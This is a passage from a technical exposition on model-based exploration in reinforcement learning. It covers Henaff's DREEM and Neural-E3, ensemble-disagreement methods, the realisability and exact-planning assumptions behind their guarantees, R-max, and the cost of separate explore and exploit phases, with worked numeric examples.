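A designer will rarely know d in advance. The agent can start by assuming that d is 2 and run DREEM for as many rounds as that value allows. If DREEM hasn't stopped by then, the agent starts again with 4, then 8, and so on. Each attempt gets a smaller share of the permitted failure probability δ than the last, so that the shares add up to δ. The total number of rounds is the same as if d were known, apart from constants and logarithms.

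### What the theorem promises and what it costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, DREEM returns a policy within ε of the best. The number of episodes it needs is of order

H⁵ × d² × |A|⁴ / ε² × log(T|M||Π|/δ),

where T is the maximum number of rounds, |M| the number of candidate models and |Π| the number of policies. The number of states doesn't appear. The number of candidates appears only inside the logarithm, so squaring it merely doubles its contribution.

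For five steps, four actions, a rank of 3 and a tolerance of 0.5, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula without the logarithm gives

3,125 × 9 × 256 / 0.25 = 28.8 million episodes.

The constants make this much worse. Henaff's proof multiplies the number of episodes per round by 36,864, which brings it to about 71 billion, still without the logarithm. With β near 1, the bound on the number of rounds is about 300, for a total of some 20 trillion episodes. The total is so large because the agent may have to find a misfit as small as 1 in 3,200, and it measures every misfit to within about 1 in 33,000 to be sure of discarding enough models. As with E3, this is a worst-case bound.

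DREEM would be hard to run even with unlimited data, because it has to go through every candidate model in each round. Henaff says this is infeasible for many problems and presents DREEM as an idealised version of a practical algorithm.

### Neural-E3

The practical algorithm, Neural-E3, replaces the set of candidates with an ensemble of four to eight neural networks. The networks start with different random weights and train on different random batches of the same data. Training adjusts each network to fit the data, and the agent never discards one. The networks continue to differ mainly where there is little data.

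In a random environment, the agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many action sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. If the environment is deterministic, it uses a search that favours predicted states far from any it has already considered. In the exploration phase, a sequence scores highly if any two networks predict that it leads to different states.

Henaff points out that, without the full set of candidates, Neural-E3's networks might all make the same wrong predictions about an unexplored region. DREEM avoids this problem because the true model is always in its set and will disagree with any model that is seriously mistaken. In Henaff's experiments, different starting weights and batches made Neural-E3's networks varied enough for exploration to succeed.

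Neural-E3 didn't use the ε/|A| test in these experiments either. Henaff fixed the length of the exploration phase for each task, which he found simpler than tuning ε. The 2019 results are evidence that disagreement is a good guide to where to explore, but the experiments didn't test it as a signal for when to stop exploring.

The stochastic combination lock is a harder version of the key lock. At each of H levels there are two good states and one dead state. In a good state, two of the four actions lead to good states at the next level and the other two lead to the dead state, from which the agent can only move to further dead states. The effects of the two good actions swap 10% of the time, so the agent can't memorise one sequence, and random bits in each observation make the state harder to recognise. In each good state at the last level, one action gives a reward of 5. A new episode puts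 the agent back at the start, so entering a dead state affects only the rest of the current episode.

| Levels | Chance of avoiding the dead states at random | Neural-E3's exploration episodes | Episodes from the theorem's formula, without constants or logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 125 | 29 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 500 | 920 million |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 750 | 7 billion |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 29 billion |

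The last column uses d = 3 and ε = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes rewards of at most 1. At every length, Neural-E3 reached the best possible reward in most of its five runs.

Henaff compared Neural-E3 with a DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), PPO (a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly), and PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar observations. On the longer locks, PPO never found the reward, and PPO with the bonus found it only after many more episodes. The DQN did well, though it often needed more episodes than Neural-E3. This surprised Henaff, because the DQN worked best with almost no random exploration. He suggested that its initial estimates might have been optimistic by chance, and found that another DQN implementation did very badly.

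The difference was clearer in a second version with misleading rewards. Moving to a dead state gave a reward of 0.1, and moving to a good state gave a penalty of 1/H, so failing as soon as possible appeared to be the best policy until an agent had seen the end of the lock. On the longer locks, only Neural-E3 found the best policy. It received less reward than the other agents while exploring, because it ignored the small rewards that drew them into the dead states.

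**Mazes.** The agent saw each maze as an image and got a new maze every episode. The reward was 2 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a wall and −0.2 for any other step. Neural-E3 explored for 50 episodes with four networks. The DQN eventually solved the smallest mazes, which were 5 × 5, but learned nothing useful on larger ones. An otherwise identical agent that explored at random did about as well as Neural-E3 on the 5 × 5 mazes but fell behind as the mazes grew. It also collected less reward during exploration. In one example, Neural-E3's networks agreed about the first 28 steps of a plan and disagreed only about the 29th, on which the agent reached the goal, because the data contained few examples of reaching the goal.

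In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to build the momentum to climb another, and gets a reward only at the top. Neural-E3, with eight networks, solved this in under 300 episodes, compared with about 1,200 for the DQN. The agent with the novelty bonus started to collect rewards only after 10,000 episodes. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, Neural-E3's lead over the DQN was smaller. Planning was too slow for the exploitation phase in both tasks, even with a perfect model, because the rewards were rare. Henaff trained a DQN on the exploration data instead, as he had for the lock.

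### Disagreement-driven exploration since 2019

Neural-E3 resembles an earlier algorithm, MAX, which uses an ensemble of models to plan towards events that the models predict differently. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) reported that MAX was at least ten times as efficient as strong alternatives in discrete environments that require directed exploration. But MAX can need a large ensemble. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) found that MAX beat a rival method when MAX used 16 or more networks, but lost to it when the ensemble was small. If the networks process images, each may need its own graphics processor.

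*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the computation that ensembles need. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has one large world model, a neural network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The ensemble consists of five small networks that each predict one step ahead, so the large model isn't duplicated. The exploration reward is the variance of the five predictions. In one set of tests, the agent explored for a million steps without a task, then received a reward function and trained a policy largely inside its world model. Across 20 simulated control tasks, it performed close to Dreamer, which had received rewards from the start. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same method to autonomous driving, using disagreement to train a world model before the agent has a specific driving task.

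Plan2Explore scores each step of a plan separately, so an agent in a maze can plan to spend every step at the same uncertain junction and count the same uncertainty each time. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. In a task with a series of rooms, this produced about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore with an identical ensemble. In a maze with obstructed doors, however, a method that seeks out rarely visited states had about twice as many successes as CIG.

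Curious agents seek out whatever they can't predict, so they may spend their time in front of a television showing random noise. Joseph and colleagues also tested this well-known weakness by adding a similar distraction to the three maze tasks. Every method without an ensemble then failed almost every time, while CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding. The members of an ensemble eventually agree about the average of the noise, so the agent stops seeking it out. This holds only if the measure of uncertainty separates noise from what the model hasn't yet learned. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the overall variance or entropy of a model's predictions mixes the two when some states are noisier than others.

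The broadest comparison so far is less favourable to disagreement. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 exploration rewards in the same Dreamer agent. Plain disagreement gave an average gain of 19.8% over nine settings, MAX 18.0% and CIG 10.7%, so CIG's refinement didn't help here. A novelty bonus that uses no ensemble gave 20.1%. Never Give Up, which combines that bonus with a reward for states that are new within the episode, did best of these at 23.8%.

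Results also depended on the environment. In control tasks where the agent could measure its joints directly, many exploration methods produced world models good enough for the agent to perform as well as one trained on the task. In Craftax, a game where the player gathers materials and makes tools, an agent using the best method reached only 51% of that performance before practising the task.

### Agreement as a reason to stop

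These later agents use disagreement to choose where to go, but not to decide when to stop. Plan2Explore explored for a fixed number of steps, as did the agents that Keller and colleagues compared. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) has no separate phases. It scores each plan by how close the plan gets to the goal and how much sampled predictions of the outcome disagree, with a fixed weight balancing the two.

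Evidence suggests that a switching test based on agreement would be risky in world models of this kind. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type models on four control tasks, added ensembles of five networks and had the models predict 50 steps ahead without observations from the real environment. When the predictions started from unfamiliar states, the networks disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues traced this to the model's internal state, which tended to drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. The models also predicted too much reward.

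A switching test that adds up disagreement over long predictions, as DREEM's does, could pass in these models even when they are badly wrong, though Berger and colleagues did not try a switching test. Disagreement about a single step remained informative. In an ensemble that predicted physical measurements directly instead of a compressed internal state, disagreement and error rose together. The problem may extend beyond ensembles, since *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that existing uncertainty estimates for world models stay low in exactly the situations the model has never encountered.

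This affects caution as well as exploration. The survey *World Models* (2026) contrasts Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for going where the ensemble disagrees, with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty there to keep the agent where its model is reliable. An agent with Plan2Explore's reward heads for the places where its predictions, including any predictions of harm, are worst. A penalty like MOPO's could prevent that, but only where the networks disagree.

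*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) instead checks its model against recorded data. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a program that predicts the effect of every action. The system compares the program's predictions with every recorded transition, and the language model repairs the program if any prediction is wrong. Once the program fits, the agent either pursues a reward that the program predicts or explores further.

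To decide what to explore, OPINE-World goes back to counting how often each action has had each effect on each type of object, so experience with one red block also applies to the next. Because types recur even when whole screens don't, this avoids E3's problem with camera images. On the 25 public games, the system raised the language model's score, which measures how efficiently it plays compared with people, from 1.5% to 78.4%. Without the part that tracks uncertainty, the score was about 20 points lower.

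Fitting all the past data is a weaker condition than DREEM's, because two programs can fit the same data and still make different predictions about an object the agent has never touched. OPINE-World acts on one program and relies on failed plans to reveal the program's mistakes. In these games, a failed plan only leads to some extra moves.

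## The assumptions of a true model in the class and exact planning

In OPINE-World's games, a wrong model wastes a few moves. Under two assumptions, DREEM provably gives the agent a near-optimal policy once exploration ends. The first is realisability, which means that the set of candidate models contains the true model, M*, and the set of policies contains the best policy for every candidate. The second is exact planning, which means that the agent finds the best exploration and exploitation policies without error.

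Both assumptions enter at the point where the agent stops. Let v(π) be the largest disagreement between any two remaining candidates under a policy π, summed over all steps. When the agent stops, it picks a candidate M̃ and plans with it. The proof has to show that M̃ is nearly right about π*, the policy that is best in the real environment, and Henaff does this with a chain of inequalities:

D(π*, M̃, M*) ≤ v(π*) ≤ v(π_explore) ≤ ε/|A|

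- **D(π*, M̃, M*) ≤ v(π*)** needs realisability. If M* is among the remaining candidates, it can't disagree with M̃ by more than the largest disagreement between any two of them.
- **v(π*) ≤ v(π_explore)** needs exact planning. The exploration policy must be the one with the largest disagreement of all.
- **v(π_explore) ≤ ε/|A|** is the switching test. It is the only part of the chain that the agent checks.

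Exploration doesn't need a true model in the set, because when candidate models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The assumption matters when the candidates agree, because without a true model in the set they could all be wrong.

### When no candidate is right

Realisability is a weak assumption for E3, because its model is a table with an entry for every state, action and next state, and some set of entries matches any MDP with those states. The assumption can fail only if the state leaves out something that affects the transitions. If the storeroom door sticks in damp weather and the robot can't sense damp, for example, no fixed probability describes whether the door will open. The same problem arises with people who change their behaviour in response to the robot.

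An agent that sees camera images can't keep such a table, so somebody has to choose a smaller class of models. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) points out that if the class is too simple, its best member may be wrong even with unlimited noise-free data. This problem, called misspecification, is hard to rule out in advance. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that realisability can be difficult to verify, and that an environment may be too complicated to model accurately even when its best policy is simple.

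**The agent refutes every candidate.** Suppose the storeroom door opens 60% of the time, but the robot's two candidate models give probabilities of 80% and 40%. Each has a misfit of 0.2 in the corridor. Because the models disagree, the robot tries the door many times. It then discards both and has no model left to plan with.

This failure is at least easy to notice. The designer can add candidates, or raise φ, the misfit above which the agent discards a model. But raising φ also raises the tolerance, which DREEM's proof sets at ε = 24H²|A|²√d × φ. With four steps, two actions and a rank of 3, ε is about 2,660 times φ. For the agent to keep either candidate, φ would have to be at least 0.2, which makes the tolerance 532 in a problem where no return exceeds 4. For a tolerance of 0.1, at least one candidate would have to be within 0.004 percentage points of the door's true chance of opening.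 These are worst-case constants, but they show how little misspecification the proof allows.

**All the candidates share an error.** This is worse, because nothing looks wrong. Suppose that both of the robot's candidates have the storeroom door locked, and that they differ only about whether the hall floor slopes:

| | Real building | Flat-floor model | Sloping-floor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot remains in the hall when it stays put | 100% | 100% | 90% (otherwise it rolls into the corridor) |
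| Moving on from the hall works | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Storeroom door opens | 80% | 0% | 0% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. The two models differ most, by about 1.47 over four steps, if the robot stays in the hall throughout, so the exploration plan is to stay there. To measure the misfit at a given step, the robot follows the plan up to that step and then takes one random action. The random action sometimes moves the robot into the corridor, but the measurement then ends, so the robot never tries the door.

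The real robot doesn't roll, so the agent discards the sloping-floor model. The flat-floor model, whose tested predictions were all correct, is now the only candidate, so the disagreement is zero and the agent stops exploring. According to this model, the storeroom is out of reach and the charger is the best choice. The robot therefore collects 1.2 per run instead of 1.76, a loss of 0.56, whereas the theorem would limit the loss to 0.1.

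E3 would avoid this mistake because the corridor would stay unknown until the robot had tried the door many times. DREEM can skip regions it has never visited, which makes it usable with camera images, but it can determine which regions are safe to skip only if one of its candidate models is correct.

Adding a third candidate with a working door would fix the example, since its predictions about the corridor would disagree with those of the other two. Henaff suggests a similar change to Neural-E3 as future work, in which the networks are trained to disagree about inputs they haven't seen so that a small ensemble behaves more like a full set of candidates.

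Continuing to compare predictions with outcomes after the switch to exploitation wouldn't help this robot, because nothing that happens on the charger contradicts its model. The comparison would catch the opposite error, where every candidate model represents a staircase as a ramp and the exploitation plan uses it, but only once the robot was already on the stairs.

### How close is close enough?

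Hardly anyone expects a model class to be exactly right. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that a nearly right class can fail badly to give even a nearly right guarantee.

The environment is a binary tree. The agent goes left or right at each step, and exactly one of the states at the last level gives a reward of 1. With 20 levels there are 524,288 such states. Even if the agent knows the whole layout of the tree, it doesn't know where the reward is, so without further help it has to check the last-level states one by one.

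The agent gets a list of d numbers, called features, for each state, and some weighted sum of these features predicts every state's value to within δ. If the predictions were exact, d well-chosen observations would be enough to work out the weights, but with a small error they aren't. A high-dimensional space can contain a huge number of almost perpendicular vectors, and Du and colleagues use a different one as the features of each state. If the weights equal the features of the rewarded state, the weighted sum is about 1 for that state and at most δ for all the others. This works whichever state has the reward, so after the agent has checked 100,000 empty states, every unchecked state still has a set of weights that would place the reward there and fit the observations to within δ.

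To find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, any algorithm therefore needs a number of runs of at least the order of

min(|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)),

where |S| is the number of states. Du and colleagues prove this both for classes of value functions and for classes of models. The features don't have to be contrived either, because random ones nearly always produce a hard case.

The result for models allows an error of δ in each transition probability separately, and a million probabilities that are each off by one in a million can add up to a total error of 1. But Du and colleagues note that some algorithms can tolerate a small total error in each next-state distribution with polynomially many samples. DREEM's misfit measures this total error, so their theorem doesn't rule out a version of DREEM that works with a nearly right candidate, but Henaff's proof doesn't cover such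 a version.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, found that an agent can avoid needing exponentially many samples by accepting a larger loss. They study a single choice among a very large number of actions, where a weighted sum of d features predicts each reward to within ε. Here ε is the error of the class, not the agent's tolerance. The agent tries a small set of actions whose features together cover every direction well, and fits the weights to the results. This magnifies the error of the class by a factor of at most order √d.

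With ε = 0.001, their formulas give:

| Features | Loss the agent accepts | Actions it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | barely above 0.001 | at least 118,000, for the worst features |
| 100 | just over 0.03 | at most 627 |
| 200 | barely above 0.001 | at least 32 billion, for the worst features |
| 200 | just over 0.042 | at most 1,350 |

The upper limits hold however many actions there are.

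Lattimore and colleagues explain that ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem because a program that learns from examples is judged on its average error over similar examples. An agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so one bad overestimate is enough to make it pick the wrong one.

The method extends to reinforcement learning with a simulator that can start from any state. The loss is then of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², so small errors in the class matter much more over long horizons. With ε = 0.001 and 100 features, this expression equals 1 when γ is 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. When γ is 0.99, it equals 100, which is also the largest possible return, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

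More recent results also add a penalty for misspecification to the usual bound, and more data can't remove it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has a penalty proportional to the number of episodes multiplied by the approximation error, and describes it as unavoidable in general. A penalty of 0.01 per episode adds up to 10,000 over a million episodes. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* extends the analysis of misspecification to methods that keep the agent's policy close to a reference policy. Earlier guarantees for these methods relied on realisability.

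To use such a bound, a designer must know the size of the misspecification. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies planning with transition probabilities whose total error is at most τ. An agent can estimate τ if it built its model from independent observations of the real environment, but for an inaccurate simulator τ is generally unknown. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that doesn't require the size of the misspecification, for a simpler problem in which a program learns to classify examples and chooses which ones to have labelled. The algorithm's guarantee applies only if the misspecification is no larger than the accuracy the designer wants.

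### Doing without a correct class

Agnostic learning does not require a correct model, but its guarantee is weaker. The agent gets a set of policies and has to perform within ε of the best one in the set. If every policy in the set is poor, a poor result still meets the guarantee.

Even this is infeasible for an agent that can only start each run from the beginning and act, unless the problem has special structure. Du and colleagues show that such an agent may need exponentially many runs even if the set contains the optimal policy and that policy is a simple rule with a clear margin between right and wrong actions. Under the same conditions, an agent that can watch an expert needs only polynomially many samples.

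Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether better resets could make up for the missing assumptions. They considered two kinds of access:

- The agent can return to any state that it has already visited.
- The agent can start runs from a distribution of states that covers the environment well.

Neither is enough by itself, but together they are enough in Block MDPs, where a few hidden states produce many observations. For example, the robot might see its three rooms through a camera. The algorithm builds a small tabular MDP that reproduces the value of every policy in the set, without learning to predict the images.

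A simulator can provide both kinds of access. Somebody would have to put a physical robot back exactly where it was and also start it in places it hasn't reached by itself. If the building has a dangerous area, good coverage could mean starting some runs there.

### Why theorists assume a perfect planner

Henaff assumes exact planning to separate the difficulty of exploration, which requires steps in the real environment, from the difficulty of planning, which requires only computation. Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) gave the same reason in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, where they introduced Metric-E3, an algorithm that learns about a state from experience in nearby states. They assume a black-box planner whose return is within β of the best. Their bound on data holds for any planner that accurate, so a designer can replace the planner without redoing the proof.

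For E3, the assumption of exact planning is easy to meet because planning takes little computation. Dynamic programming goes through every next state for every state, action and step, which takes about N² × |A| × T multiplications. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, that is 2,000, and doubling the horizon doubles that number.

Large problems can have too many states for any computer to store the table. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels, for example, has 2^100 possible values. Sparse sampling, which Kakade and colleagues mention as one way to build their planner, avoids the table by simulating a tree of possible futures from the current state. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. If the agent simulates each of two actions ten times at every step, a ten-step plan takes about 20^10, or ten trillion,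 simulated transitions for a single decision.

DREEM's exploration plan is even harder to compute. Dynamic programming relies on scoring one state at a time, but the disagreement between two models depends on where the same policy leads in each.

Better algorithms can't solve this in general. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied problems with only two or three actions, where only the rewards are random and the best achievable values are exact weighted sums of d known features. The number of samples needed to find a good policy is polynomial in d, but no algorithm finds one in polynomial time unless NP = RP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a quick randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

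The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses are satisfied. In the MDP:

1. A state is one complete setting of the variables.
2. In each state, the agent gets a clause that the current setting violates and flips one of the three variables in it.
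3. If the puzzle has a solution, at least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to it.
4. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. Running out of time earns a reward so rare that a fast algorithm will almost certainly never see it.

An algorithm that quickly found a good policy would also quickly solve the puzzle, and puzzles of this type are among the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. The algorithm may query the reward and next state for any state and action it can name, so the hard part is computing a plan.

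Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They showed that the computing time is exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proved another hardness result under a different realisability condition. All these results concern the hardest problems in a class, so a planner may still do well on the problems a designer faces, though no one can guarantee this in advance.

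### What planner error does to the switching test

Suppose the exploration planner always finds a policy whose disagreement is within η of the largest possible. If the agent's plan passes the test, its disagreement is at most ε/|A|, so no policy has a disagreement above ε/|A| + η. The rest of the proof is unchanged and limits the loss to |A| times the largest disagreement, so the loss is now at most ε + |A|η.

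For the robot, with ε = 0.1, two actions and η = 0.02, stopping guarantees a loss of at most 0.14. A designer who knows η can restore the bound of 0.1 by lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.03, but the robot must then explore more. This works only if η is below 0.05, which is a strict requirement because the total disagreement over four steps can be as high as 8.

If η has no known limit, the fact that the agent has stopped exploring doesn't guarantee anything about its loss. Take the two candidates from the earlier example, in which the storeroom door opens 80% or 40% of the time. The best exploration plan goes to the corridor and tries the door, and its total disagreement is 2. Suppose the planner looks only one step ahead. The candidates agree about everything within one step of the hall, so the planner may return the plan of sitting on the charger, which has a disagreement of zero.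 The agent then stops before taking a step. Here η is 2, and the formula gives a loss of up to 4.1, although no return can exceed 4. If the agent picks the 40% model, it never leaves the charger and loses 0.56 on every run.

The test also returns zero when the candidates really do agree. E3 would fail in the same way with this planner. No unknown state is one step from the hall, so the agent would estimate its chance of reaching an unknown state as zero, when the correct figure is 99.2%.

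An error in the exploitation planner does less damage. If the policy it returns is within ζ of the best in the chosen model, the loss is at most ε + ζ. The error does not affect the switching test, so the agent still gathers all the data it needs, which extra computation on the exploitation plan could not replace. The agent can reduce ζ later with more computation and no further steps in the real environment.

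Kakade and colleagues worked out the combined effect for Metric-E3, which uses the same planner for both plans. With return measured as average reward per step, and a model whose errors are at most α, the final policy's loss is at most

ε + 2β + 2α(T + 1).

One β in the bound comes from the halting test, where the planner may have missed a way to reach unknown states, and the other comes from the exploitation plan. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.05, α = 0.001 and ten steps, the bound is 0.222, nearly half of which is planning error. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound because the test uses the probability of leaving the known states, which directly limits how much reward the agent could be missing.

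A designer can test an exploration planner for weaknesses by copying one of the models, changing how a single remote door behaves in the copy so that the two models disagree, and checking whether the planner finds a route to that door. The switching test is unreliable if the planner finds no route, but η could still be large elsewhere even if it finds one.

### Whether the idealised theorems are still useful

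Henaff defends DREEM as a way to isolate the main ideas behind a practical algorithm, and Neural-E3 is some evidence for this. Neural-E3 takes from the theorem the rule of exploring where the models disagree. It violates both assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it still solved the longer locks with misleading rewards.

There is also reason to expect smaller planning errors during exploration, where they matter more. Henaff observes that disagreement often gives the planner a signal to follow at many steps, whereas the real reward may come only at the end. But in the maze example, the networks disagreed only about the 29th step, so a planner that searched fewer steps ahead would have found nothing to explore.

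*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) notes that researchers often design algorithms around an "oracle", a black box that solves some computational problem, and then replace it with a practical method. This approach works well in ordinary machine learning, where gradient descent usually finds good solutions. The paper also credits it with many improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms, but says researchers haven't agreed on which oracles to assume there.

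This is good evidence that the theorems help people design exploration methods, but much weaker evidence for the guarantee itself. Du and colleagues' tree shows that a nearly true assumption doesn't always give a nearly true conclusion, and Neural-E3's experiments didn't use the switching test. An experiment on the guarantee would have to use that test to end exploration, in an environment where the designer knows the models share an error.

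## What separate phases cost and what they gain

An agent can learn efficiently by blending exploration and exploitation in a single plan, without a test for when to switch between them. The algorithms with the best known guarantees for small MDPs do this. Separate phases therefore need some advantage other than efficient learning to justify them.

### R-max: one plan for both aims

Like E3, R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) counts how often the agent has tried each action and uses one extra state to represent everything unknown. In R-max, however, every action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to this state, which gives the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step. The agent computes the best T-step policy in this model, follows it for T steps or until another action becomes known, and then plans again.

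Suppose the delivery robot knows the hall and the corridor but not the storeroom. Its model predicts a reward of 1 per step as soon as it gets through the door. With four steps left, the robot estimates a return of 1.76 for heading to the door and 1.2 for the charger, so it heads to the door. If the room turned out to be empty, the robot would learn this after enough visits and return to the charger.

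Researchers had used this approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, as a practical trick for years before Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it formally. Every reward in the optimistic model is at least as large as the real one, so the plan's value in the model is at least the best achievable value. The plan can do worse in reality than in the model only on runs where it tries an unknown action. If this happens with probability p, the average reward per step falls short by at most p × Rmax. So for any tolerance α, either the plan is within α of the best or it tries an unknown action with probability at least α/Rmax.

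An R-max agent always either explores or exploits, but it doesn't know in advance which it will do. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this property because they designed R-max for games, where an opponent can keep the agent away from unfamiliar states, so an agent that has decided to explore may be unable to.

R-max also considers known rewards when deciding where to explore. Unlike E3, it lets the robot stay in a familiar storeroom that already gives the maximum reward. It also stops trying the hatch that opens once in fifty tries, because each try gives up a reward of 0.3 at the charger for a 2% chance of at most three steps with a reward of 1, an expected reward of at most 0.06.

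### How many steps each approach needs

R-max treats an action as known after about (4NT × Rmax/ε)³ tries. In the earlier example with ten states and ten steps, that is 10⁹ tries per action, ignoring the constant, compared with E3's 10¹² visits per state. The improvement comes from a better simulation lemma, not from optimism. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that each transition probability has to be accurate only to ε/(NT × Rmax), instead of roughly the square of that, and the same lemma would help E3. Even the cubed bound is higher than necessary, since estimating a probability to within one in a thousand normally takes about a million tries. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005) describes the worst-case bounds of E3 and R-max as similar.

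Later work reduced the bounds much further. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε below the best, with return discounted by γ. For R-max, this number is of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

The S² factor comes from the model's S next-state probabilities for each of the S × A state-action pairs, all of which must be accurate for the proof to hold. Delayed Q-learning estimates only the value of each pair, and its bound is linear in S but grows faster as ε shrinks. *Model-based reinforcement learning* later showed that a slightly modified R-max also has a bound linear in S, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

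*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an optimistic algorithm for learning in episodes that needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 1, the formula gives 20,000 episodes, or 200,000 steps. E3's bound was 10¹⁵ steps, although E3 also has to work without resets.

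Earlier algorithms reached the best rate only after a long burn-in. UCBVI (2017) needed S³AH³ episodes, or two million in this example. A burn-in also limits the newest result, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026). Its regret bound over K episodes has a main term of √(SAK), which doesn't grow with the horizon, and a second term of order S⁸A³. With ten states and two actions, the main term exceeds the second only after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

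### The price of a switch

The cost of separation is easiest to measure with two slot machines, where there is only one state and nothing to plan. The machines' average payoffs differ by a gap, Δ, and individual payoffs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. An explore-then-commit agent plays both machines equally often, then picks the one that has paid more and plays it for the rest of the T rounds. If it plays each machine n times before committing, its expected regret, as Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) write it in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, is

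Δ × (n + (T − 2n) × P(wrong choice)).

Suppose the designer must choose n knowing only that the gap is at most 1. If the gap is 1, the agent loses n during exploration. If the gap is about 1/√n, the agent often picks the wrong machine and then loses about 1/√n in every remaining round, or roughly T/√n in total. A longer exploration phase increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two balance at n = T^(2/3), where each is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is a loss of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with √T = 1,000 for the best blended methods.

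Most of that difference comes from fixing the length of the exploration phase in advance. Garivier and colleagues also analyse an agent that alternates between the machines until their average payoffs are far enough apart. In a run of a million rounds, the averages must differ by about 0.16 for the agent to stop alternating after 1,000 plays of each machine. This agent's regret is at most 32√T + 2Δ, and the bound for their blended algorithm, UCB*, is 33√T + Δ. Switching based on the data therefore gives the same √T growth in the worst case as blending.

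A smaller cost remains for any given pair of machines. As T grows, the lowest achievable regret approaches a multiple of log(T)/Δ, and Garivier and colleagues proved what the multiple is in each case:

| | Blended | Best data-dependent switch | Phase of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | no suitable length |
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

Even the best switching rule thus has twice the regret of the best blended method. The proof compares the evidence each play provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. To make a wrong choice sufficiently unlikely, the agent needs a ratio of about log T against any hypothesis in which the other machine is better. Each play adds d²/2 to this ratio on average, where d is the difference between the machine's true mean and its mean under that hypothesis.

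When the agent plays both machines equally, the possibility that is hardest to rule out is that both averages lie near the midpoint, each off by Δ/2. One play of each machine adds only Δ²/4 to the evidence against this, so the agent needs 4 log(T)/Δ² plays of each. A blended agent plays the better-looking machine nearly all the time and knows its average almost exactly. It only has to rule out that the other machine's average is higher than its estimate by Δ or more. Each play of that machine adds Δ²/2 to the evidence, so 2 log(T)/Δ² plays are enough. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, these formulas give about 1,380 plays of the worse machine for the switching rule and 690 for the blended agent.

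The result assumes that the agent samples both machines equally while it explores. Without such a restriction, a blended algorithm could count as an exploration phase that never ends, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) also notes. Equal sampling is the best way to find out which of two such machines is better, so it has no disadvantage if only the final choice matters.

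The penalty can also be smaller with more machines. With 101 machines, all but one equally bad, a good switching rule has at most about 10% more regret than the best blended method in the long run. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that a factor of two is the worst case. In their simulations with a gap of 0.2, the switching rule did very well on short runs and fell behind only when T was much larger than 250. They still regard its failure in such a simple problem as a strong sign that separate phases are suboptimal in harder problems.

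### One data set for every reward

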